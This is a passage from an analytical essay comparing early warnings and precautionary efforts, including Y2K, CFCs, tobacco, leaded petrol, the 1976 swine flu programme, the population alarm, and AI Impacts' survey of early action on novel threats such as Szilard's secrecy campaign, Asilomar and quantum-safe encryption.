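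Quiggin thought many organisations should have waited until systems failed before repairing them, and that incentives explained why they did not. An executive whose computers broke down could expect blame and lawsuits, whereas nobody was likely to lose a job for checking too much. Consultants earned money from the work, and no organised group gained from opposing it.

Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that did little used the same commercial software as everyone else. When American companies such as IBM and Microsoft corrected their products, Italian and Korean customers received the corrections too. Countries that started late could also use tools and lists of known faults that others had paid for. If they are right, these countries' good results show that they benefited from early spending elsewhere, much as late buyers of solar panels did.

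This explanation fits small businesses and schools quite well, since they mostly ran standard programs on ordinary personal computers. It is less convincing for programs that Italian or Korean banks and ministries had written for themselves, because foreign suppliers could not correct those.

Another reply is that less prepared countries depended less on computers. That may be true of Russia, where many power stations had old controls that did not use dates, but South Korea and Italy had advanced industries and large modern banks.

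Unprepared organisations may also have repaired faults after the date without reporting them, since companies rarely publicise their errors. The Sheffield case shows that serious mistakes could go unnoticed for months. But IDC put American spending on repairs in 2000 and 2001 at only $13 billion, about a tenth of what the country had spent preparing. Many small American organisations had done nothing to prepare, so this figure should have been larger if hidden faults had been both common and expensive.

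Which side is right seems to depend on how much a breakdown would cost the business. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking and correcting a program in advance costs $5,000, and that 2 percent of programs would otherwise fail badly. Repairing a failed program costs $20,000, plus the business's losses from the breakdown. Checking in advance is then cheaper only if those losses would exceed $230,000. A payroll office that can write cheques by hand for a week should wait, while a bank that can't settle its payments should check everything.

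The comparison changes if many systems fail at the same time. Repairs take longer when every company needs the same programmers at once, and one bank's failure can stop payments at others. The countries and firms that did little were not a test of this danger, because the large banks and utilities they relied on had mostly made repairs.

The evidence therefore supports much of the work on large, custom-built systems and gives good reason to think that the blanket checking of minor ones was wasteful. Nobody can reliably estimate the waste, because researchers would have needed to run unrepaired copies of a random sample of systems into 2000 and count the serious failures.

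### Two successes compared

| | Ozone layer | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None; damage built up over decades | Known to the second |
| Testing in advance | Laboratory chemistry and measurements of the air | Engineers could set a clock forward |
| Estimated cost | $235 billion from 1987 to 2060, in a 1997 study for the Canadian government | $308 billion, mostly in the late 1990s |
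| Who had to agree | Most governments, and above all those of countries that made CFCs | Mainly each organisation's own managers |
| Evidence about doing nothing | Simulations based on tested chemistry | Countries and firms that did little |

The year 2000 problem had a fixed date that nobody could postpone, which made it easy to get people to act. But the fixed date also made it hard to adjust the effort as evidence came in. Governments could begin with a 50 percent cut in CFCs and tighten it once they knew what had caused the ozone hole, whereas a company that waited to see whether others had trouble on 1 January 2000 had no time left to prepare.

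Agreement was easier to reach on the year 2000 problem than on the ozone layer because an organisation that repaired its own payroll program got most of the benefit. Governments mainly had to help companies share information, and a 1998 American law protected companies that did so from some lawsuits. A country that gave up CFCs alone was still exposed to extra ultraviolet light because of other countries' emissions, so it needed them to give up CFCs too.

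Tests carried risks. In June 1999 Los Angeles cut the power at a sewage plant to rehearse for the new year, a gate closed, and millions of gallons of sewage flowed into a park. Still, a company could test its own machines as often as it liked, while scientists could test the ozone layer's response to 70 years of emissions only in a model.

Programmers have another chance to collect the evidence they lacked in 2000. Many older systems store time as a count of seconds from the start of 1970, and that count will reach its maximum on 19 January 2038. The systems' owners can copy a random sample of them now, set the copies' clocks past that date and see how many of the failures would matter.

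## Ignored warnings and false alarms

Governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after the first scientific warning. They took much longer to act on most of the hazards described in the European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*.

The first volume, from 2001, has 14 case studies, including asbestos, medical X-rays, overfishing and mad cow disease. The editors asked each author when the first credible warning came, how officials responded, what the action or inaction cost, and what others could learn. *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency chapter that draws the cases together, reports that effective action usually came years or decades after the warning, and sometimes more than a century after. The authors found the question about costs the hardest to answer, so the volume provides weaker evidence about the costs of delay than about the delay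 itself.

The lessons include paying for long-term monitoring, comparing a product with its alternatives, keeping regulators independent of industry, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern. The editors also describe a common mistake, treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. For example, British officials assumed that mad cow disease, which vets identified in 1986, did not pass from cow to calf. Research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that it did.

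The second volume, from 2013, added 20 cases, among them leaded petrol, passive smoking and mobile phones. The European Environment Agency concluded from the historical cases of ignored warnings that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier. The agency chose authors who already knew their subjects well, including some who had taken part in the events. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol, had done some of the research that helped end its use. Such authors know the evidence well, but they are judging a dispute in which they took a side.

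### Tobacco and leaded petrol

| | Tobacco | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| First scientific warning | 1912 | 1922 |
| Strong evidence of harm to the public | 1950–1956 | 1965–1979 |
| First national restrictions | 1960s | 1970s |
| Effective regulation | 1990s and 2000s in most rich countries | 1986 in the United States, 2000 in the European Union |

In 1912 the American doctor Isaac Adler suggested that smoking might cause lung cancer, then a rare disease. The evidence became strong in 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in British hospitals to 649 men who had other illnesses. Only two of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then followed about 40,000 British doctors. By 1956 they had found that the heaviest smokers were dying of lung cancer at more than 20 times the rate of non-smokers.

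Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, and the United States required a mild warning on packets from 1966. High taxes and bans on smoking at work mostly came decades later. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans since 1964, and that measures against it had prevented 8 million early deaths.

Nobody knows how many lives governments would have saved by acting sooner against smoking, but a rough estimate is possible for the United States. Americans smoked about 5 trillion cigarettes between 1954 and 1964. The historian Robert Proctor's rule of thumb, one death per million cigarettes, implies about 5 million eventual deaths. If stronger measures in 1954 had cut smoking by a tenth over those years, they would have saved roughly 500,000 lives.

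Tobacco, the most famous ignored warning, is weak evidence for acting before harm appears, because the worst of the delay came after the harm was clear. Lung cancer deaths in the United States had already risen from fewer than 3,000 in 1930 to 18,000 in 1950, and most scientists who studied the question accepted that smoking was the cause by the late 1950s. But the case does undermine the assumption, common in arguments for waiting, that governments will act promptly once the damage is clear.

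Leaded petrol is a better example of a missed warning. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop engines from knocking, and its chemist Thomas Midgley, who later invented CFCs, chose a lead compound. Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of lead, but admitted that nobody had collected any data.

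In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died within days. At a government conference the following May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before anybody noticed. The companies answered that no one had shown any harm to the public. They suspended sales while a committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not continue it, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

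Robert Kehoe, the scientist who led much of this work, argued that lead in the body was natural, because he found it even in people who did not handle the additive. But his first comparison group worked in the same contaminated factory, and the villagers he later tested in rural Mexico cooked and ate with utensils that contained lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that modern Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as was natural. In 1979 Needleman and others reported that schoolchildren with a lot of lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with little, although none had obvious symptoms.

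The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to clean up exhaust. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency also limited lead on health grounds, in case engineers invented a converter that could tolerate it. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the drop in the amount of lead used in petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

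Doctors in 1925 could not have measured such an effect. They did know that lead is poisonous and builds up in the body, and a ban would have had to rest on that. Alcohol was available as a substitute, though it was more expensive. Midgley had driven to a meeting of engineers in 1921 on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol and praised it as a fuel, and about two dozen other industrial countries were using additives other than lead, mostly alcohol. But by 1925 Midgley and his employer were insisting that no alternative to lead existed.

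### How companies manufactured doubt

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. These show that in December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, company heads met at a New York hotel and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. Much of the money went to studies of other possible causes of disease.

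Their advisers were less doubtful in private. Three scientists from the British industry toured American laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of those they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. Brown & Williamson, a tobacco company, described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

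Tobacco companies could not hide the deaths from lung cancer, so they disputed the cause. This worked without persuading anyone that cigarettes were safe, because the belief that scientists still disagreed gave smokers an excuse to put off quitting and let politicians call for more research. More was always possible, since no study of smokers can rule out every other difference between them and non-smokers. In 1960 only about a third of American doctors considered smoking a major cause of lung cancer.

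In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway show that some of the same people cast doubt on the evidence for several hazards. The physicist Frederick Seitz directed a $45 million medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds from 1979, and later became a prominent critic of climate science. The physicist Fred Singer disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone layer, passive smoking and global warming. Oreskes and Conway think the two men acted mainly from a belief, formed during the Cold War, that regulation leads towards socialism. Companies such as ExxonMobil had a more direct interest in avoiding regulation.

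The documents prove that companies set out to create doubt, but we can't tell from them how many years of delay this caused. Nicotine addiction and governments' dependence on tobacco taxes may also have slowed action. An industry's denial also doesn't show that a danger is real, since honest companies dispute charges against their products too. In 1977, makers of diet foods and drinks campaigned against a proposed American ban on the sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the effect was specific to rats.

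### The audit of 88 alleged false alarms

Saccharin is one of only four cases, out of 88, that Hansen and Tickner accepted as false alarms in the 2013 volume. For the 2001 volume, the editors had invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none of the examples suitable. Hansen and Tickner gathered their cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts. Most came from a few books, including *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* by the American Council on Science and Health, which has taken money from industry. They then compared each claim with the findings of international scientific panels, or with national reviews and journal articles if no panel had reported.

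| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, passive smoking and lung cancer |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
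| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

In 1971, American officials had farmers plant extra maize to guard against a crop disease that then did little damage. Regulators made the mistake of being slow to approve food irradiation, a safe way of killing bacteria.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their results support the narrower conclusion that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. Critics of regulation had presumably picked their best examples, yet at least 28 of the 88 cases they listed were real dangers. The four false alarms among the 88 don't show how often precautions prove unnecessary, because in 43 cases the science was unsettled or regulators had never acted. Among the cases with a clear verdict, 28 risks were real and four were not, so one in eight was a false alarm.

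Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria could classify a risk as real without any demonstrated harm. He cites cases in which Hansen and his co-authors relied on regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions or on the lack of a known safe dose. The Scientific Alliance, a British group sceptical of environmental regulation, complained on Cambridge Network that calling the question of genetically modified crops unsettled looks more like activism than a defensible judgement. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

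The definition also excludes exaggerated risks. If regulators spend billions on a tiny but real risk, the case does not count as a false alarm, although many critics of over-regulation have such cases in mind.

Another problem is that nobody records the benefits people forgo. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Nobody can identify those people, because polluted air also kills many others. Similarly, people who catch food poisoning don't know whether irradiation would have prevented it. Hansen and Tickner think the delay over irradiation did little harm because better hygiene could achieve the same result, but they cite an estimate that food-borne illness still cost the United States up to $5.3 billion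 a year in the early 1990s, which suggests hygiene had not improved enough.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 about a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which had killed at least 40 million people. The timing also fitted popular theories about flu. One was that big epidemics came every 11 years, based on just three epidemics, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another was that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years.

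David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended making enough vaccine for the whole country. A member of the advisory committee suggested storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer and others thought distribution would then take too long, since in 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. On 24 March, after an expert panel unanimously supported the plan, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

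The evidence soon weakened. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. No outbreak followed in the southern hemisphere's winter, from June to August. But the programme went ahead in October, after Congress agreed to take on the legal liability that insurers refused to cover.

Officials suspended the programme in mid-December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated. They had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 extra cases. The pandemic never came. Federal and state agencies had spent about $124 million on the programme, and the government paid another $83 million to people who said the vaccine had injured them.

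The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) they criticised experts for trusting theories built on little evidence, and officials for deciding more in March than they needed to. Ford had to order the vaccine in March, but he could have decided later whether to use it. Nobody had said in advance what evidence would change the plan. Some experts privately put the chance of a pandemic as low as 2 percent, but nobody gave the president a number.

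Even at such odds, buying the vaccine was defensible. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million was worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above about 2 percent, or 4 percent if it prevented only half the loss. This calculation leaves out the side effects, which were a reason to store the vaccine until the virus returned. Storing it would have delayed protection if the virus had spread. But by September, officials had six months of evidence that the virus was not spreading, and they had no plan for using that evidence.

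### The population alarm

Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from debates about pollution, products and health, so they do not include the alarm about population growth. That alarm contributed to far more suffering. In the late 1960s the world's population was about 3.5 billion and growing by 2 percent a year. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and doubted that India could feed another 200 million people by 1980.

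Famines killed perhaps 3 or 4 million people in the 1970s. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted new short-stemmed varieties and used more fertiliser and irrigation. World population has more than doubled since 1968, and the food available per person has risen by about a quarter.

The prevention paradox does not explain why Ehrlich's famine forecast failed. Fear of famine had helped attract funding for the research behind the new wheat, but that research began in Mexico in the 1940s, and the seeds were already growing in India when the book came out. Ehrlich had also said that no crash programme could prevent the deaths. In 2009 he and his wife Anne defended the book, arguing that modern farming uses up groundwater and soil and that the danger was still ahead. They may be right about the soil and water, but the book had predicted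 the deaths for the 1970s.

Ehrlich thought the United States should have backed a proposal to sterilise all Indian men with three or more children, and called it "coercion in a good cause". India had run a family planning programme since 1952. In the 1960s President Johnson used American food aid to press India to expand it, and the World Bank and other donors later helped fund it. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. State governments then set sterilisation quotas. Officials withheld wages, licences and ration cards from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people in the year to March 1977, three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths.

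The historian Matthew Connelly argues in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) that foreign experts and donors share the blame, because they had promoted numerical targets for years and kept up their support during the emergency. The timing suggests that their alarm alone was not enough to cause widespread forced sterilisation. The alarm and the foreign money were there well before 1975, but forced sterilisation became common only after Gandhi had silenced her critics, and it largely stopped when voters removed her in 1977.

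In China the influence was less direct. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces part of the one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across European computer models of population and resources in 1978. He projected that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. Other scholars reply that party leaders already favoured strict limits. Before the policy began, an earlier, partly coercive campaign had already reduced births from almost six per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979. Under the policy, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people in 1983 alone, many against their will.

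China ended the one-child limit in 2016 and now encourages births, but its population is shrinking and ageing. Ford could stop a vaccination programme within days, but no later government can undo a sterilisation campaign or replace the children who were never born. Most of the harm came from the measures governments chose. Girls' schooling and voluntary contraception would also have slowed population growth, and they would have been worth having even if the food forecasts were wrong.

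### Telling good warnings from bad ones

The sociologist Allan Mazur looked for signs that could help officials judge a warning before they know how it turns out. He studied 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971 and, using later evidence, judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, the valid warnings more often began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and the mistaken ones with a government official or a campaign group. Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they did not come in the middle of other health scares, but the amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether they were valid.

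Mazur's signs fit the cases here fairly well. Ehrlich wrote a popular book at a time of many environmental alarms, while Doll and Hill published hospital data in a medical journal. But the signs are only tendencies. Hansen and Tickner class the danger from the pesticide DDT as real, even though Rachel Carson was a writer without a research post when she warned about it in 1962, and her warning came soon after a false scare about cranberries.

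Agreement among experts was a poor guide. The scientists who advised Ford on flu were unanimous, whereas those at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol were divided. The basis for each warning was more informative. Henderson relied on centuries of experience with lead poisoning, and only the dose was in doubt. Ford's advisers knew that the virus could infect people but had to guess at the crucial question of whether it would spread. Ehrlich projected population growth but underestimated how much farmers would change their methods.

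Checking whether a warning held up against new evidence also helped to tell real dangers from false alarms. The case against smoking grew stronger with each large study, while the swine flu warning weakened within months. India's record harvest of 1968 should have raised doubts about Ehrlich's forecast in the year he published it. This test works only if people keep collecting evidence, and no independent researchers did so on leaded petrol for 40 years. The test is also easier to apply in hindsight, and almost any rule can be made to fit so few cases.

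None of these collections shows how often warnings in general come true. The agency chose mostly known harms, so nearly every warning in its volumes is right. Hansen and Tickner start from complaints about regulation, so they would miss an unnecessary rule that no book discussed. In Mazur's sample, 42 percent of the warnings were wrong, but he took his cases from an earlier list of public controversies, which leaves out warnings that attracted little attention.

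To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which were right. The closest thing to such a list is the register of suspected causes of cancer that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has kept since the 1970s. The agency revises its classifications as evidence comes in, and in 1999 it took saccharin off its list of possible causes. But it requires strong evidence to declare anything probably safe. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, it had declared one substance probably safe and left hundreds of others unclassified for lack of evidence.

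## Efforts made decades before a new kind of threat

Most of the hazards in the European Environment Agency's case studies came from products that people were already using. It is harder to prepare for a danger that doesn't exist yet and is unlike anything people have faced. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past attempts to do this because early work on AI safety is a similar attempt.

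For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 possible cases, which the group had found by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a bounty for leads. He scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Grace traces most of the criteria to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thought these features made AI safety work look unpromising.

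| Criterion | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | Solutions to older threats were of little use | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists shared the worry | 2 |
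| Specificity | The solution was useful only against this threat | 2 |

For comparison, Korzekwa also scored two cases that the researcher Katja Grace had already studied in depth. The physicist Leo Szilard's effort to keep nuclear research secret from Germany scored 7.24, and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering scored 5.70. Among the new cases, antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, and the year 2000 problem scored 5.76.

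Korzekwa found no clear example of what he was looking for, but he thought six cases deserved more study. They were an early warning about antibiotic resistance, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, preparations for severe solar storms, efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus, and two early projects on encryption that quantum computers can't break.

### What half an hour per case can show

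The order of the scores means little. On average, Korzekwa's high estimate for a case was 80 percent above his low one, and more than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilard's score. Nobody else rated the cases independently. The order also depends heavily on the weights, since the number of years in advance makes up 20 of the 44 points. The year 2000 problem scored slightly higher than Asilomar, although Korzekwa thought programmers could have fixed it easily at fairly short notice.

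In the survey, a brief search by interested people turned up no clear precedent. None of the seven criteria measures success, so the survey doesn't show that early efforts usually fail.

Korzekwa's main observation is that even people who seemed to be working without feedback could usually learn along the way. The cases averaged only 3.8 on the criterion for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. Those who prepared New Orleans for a storm like Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and Swiss planners who fortified the Alps against invasion could watch other countries' wars.

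He offers two readings. If feedback is common even where people expect none, those who work on AI safety will probably get some too. Alternatively, AI may be a rare exception, because people might have only one chance to get control of a very powerful system right. The survey doesn't show which reading is correct. Efforts without feedback would also be rare if people seldom start or continue work that gives them no sign of progress, which is possible.

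### Leo Szilard and the chain reaction

In 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian who had recently fled Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron releases two, those two can strike two more atoms and release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British government to keep it secret. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the War Office refused, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, after he warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes the patent as an attempt to control how others used the idea. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace he thinks Szilard mainly wanted to interest the British military.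 The patent neither gave Szilard that control nor interested the military.

In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Britain's leading physicists were unimpressed, with good reason. Wellerstein shows on his blog, Restricted Data, that the patent described the wrong reaction. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, and one of Szilard's main examples relied on a particle that nobody had observed.

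In December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Weeks later he learned that German chemists had split uranium, and he cancelled the request. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

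In March 1939 experiments in New York showed that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard and his friends then asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Americans, Britons and Danes were willing, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from only two refugees. A misleading news report had also led him to think that the main facts were already leaking out in America. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

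Secrecy worked better after the war began. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By the summer of 1940 a committee of physicists was screening all American papers on fission.

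*New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project. It adds that this may have made little difference, since the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution. He gives less credit to the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939, because a British report in 1941 did more to start the bomb programme.

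Szilard's high score therefore combines two efforts. His patent came 11 years before the first bomb and accomplished almost nothing. The secrecy that may have mattered came five years before the bomb, when scientists already knew about fission and Europe was at war. But his earlier work did prepare him to understand at once what fission might make possible.

### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague worried that the new DNA might endanger laboratory workers if it got into living bacteria, and Berg put off further experiments.

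In July 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists called for a voluntary halt to the experiments they thought most dangerous. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the halt. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present, and recommended resuming the work under strict rules.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of recombinant DNA research, issued in 1976. Precautions ranged from standard laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Some experiments required bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose their funding. Companies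 followed the guidelines voluntarily.

The danger turned out to be minimal. Berg and Singer write that scientists carried out millions of experiments over the next 20 years without any documented hazard to public health. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the original fears "greatly overstated". By Hansen and Tickner's definition this looks like a false alarm, but its burden was fairly small, because the halt lasted about seven months and officials relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. The planners of the 1976 swine flu programme had no similar plan for changing course.

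Nobody knows whether the precautions would have been enough against a real danger. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers had believed. Grace also points out that halving the rate of escapes helps little if a single escape would be catastrophic. If an organism would otherwise escape about once a month, the precaution delays the catastrophe by roughly one month. The scientists were also judging their own work, and many wanted to resume it and avoid outside regulation. Berg and others noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be.

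Asilomar is a better example of quick action than of foresight, because the organisers could already do the experiments that worried them. One of them, David Baltimore, recalls that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that people might one day buy the drug in shops, take too little of it and so make their microbes resistant. The first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria came before this warning, although Korzekwa dates them more than 20 years after it. Fleming said in the lecture that resistance had "occasionally happened in the body", as ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics* quotes him.

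*The Silent Pandemic*, a 2026 review, recounts that in 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain identified bacteria that could destroy penicillin. According to *History of Drug-Resistant Microbes*, a book chapter, doctors had reported by 1942 that *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, was becoming more resistant in patients. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the resistant share of *S. aureus* samples rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948.

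The error matters because lead time strongly affects the survey's scores. On Korzekwa's scale, acting 20 years ahead scores 9.6 and acting with no lead scores 2.75. If he credited Fleming with 20 years, correcting this would lower the total from 7.11 to about 4.0, below the score for Hurricane Katrina.

Fleming was also only partly right about the cause of resistance. A few staphylococci could already make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and heavy use of the drug killed the bacteria competing with them. This happens even when patients take the correct dose. Britain restricted penicillin to prescriptions in 1947, but resistance was already spreading in hospitals, where doctors controlled the treatment.

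Waiting seemed to work for a while because companies kept finding new drugs. They introduced more than 20 classes of antibiotic by 1962, according to *Bacterial Natural Product Drug Discovery for New Antibiotics*, but no new class reached the market between then and 2000. In 1954, the British doctor Lindsey Batten was among those who warned of a coming crisis, but Zimmer (2016) writes that people ignored them. The European Union did not ban the last antibiotics used to speed the growth of farm animals until 2006, 37 years after a British government committee called for restrictions.

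In 2024 an international research group estimated in *The Lancet* that antibiotic resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. That estimate counts the deaths that would have been avoided if ordinary drugs had worked against the same infections. It rises to 4.71 million if it counts all the deaths that would have been avoided without those infections. By the narrower measure, the group projected 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Since 1990, deaths from resistance had fallen by more than half among children under five but risen by more than 80 percent among people aged 70 and over.

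Neither total measures how many lives governments would have saved by heeding the early warnings. Any use of antibiotics leads to some resistance, and strict limits would have kept the drugs from some people who needed them. The case for earlier action is strongest for uses with little or no medical benefit, such as treating colds or fattening healthy animals.

### Encryption that quantum computers can't break

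A current effort comes closer to what Korzekwa was looking for. Much of internet encryption relies on calculations that ordinary computers can't do in a reasonable time, such as finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a number hundreds of digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could do these calculations quickly. No publicly known quantum computer is large enough yet.

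The danger starts before a quantum computer can break today's encryption, because a spy can copy encrypted data now and read it later. Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 25 years, needs 10 years to change its encryption, and such a computer arrives in 20 years. A record sent just before the change is complete must stay secret until year 35, but the spy could read it from year 20. To protect every record, the hospital would have had to finish the change five years ago.

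The cryptographer Michele Mosca's general rule is that some data will be exposed if x + y > z, where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to switch to quantum-safe encryption, and z is the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption. The time to act can therefore run out before anyone has built such a computer. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are less urgent because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. Satellites and other equipment with signature checks that nobody can update are an exception.

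Researchers held the first conference on the problem in 2006. In 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to propose replacements and attack one another's designs. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a leading candidate, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. NIST issued its first three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on secret keys and two for signatures. In 2025 it chose a backup for the key-agreement standard that relies on different mathematics.

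The contest produced useful feedback decades before the threat was expected, which fits Korzekwa's first reading, but the feedback was incomplete. Cryptographers can test the new methods against ordinary computers and known quantum attacks, but they can't prove that nobody will find a better attack. Many companies therefore combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

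| Who set the deadline | What should happen, and by when |
|---|---|
| European Union countries | Begin the change by the end of 2026, protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030 and most others by 2035 |
| US National Security Agency | Require the new methods in most new equipment for national security systems from January 2027 |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Find what needs changing by 2028, finish the most important changes by 2031 and the rest by 2035 |
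| NIST (draft plan of 2024) | Discourage common older methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 |

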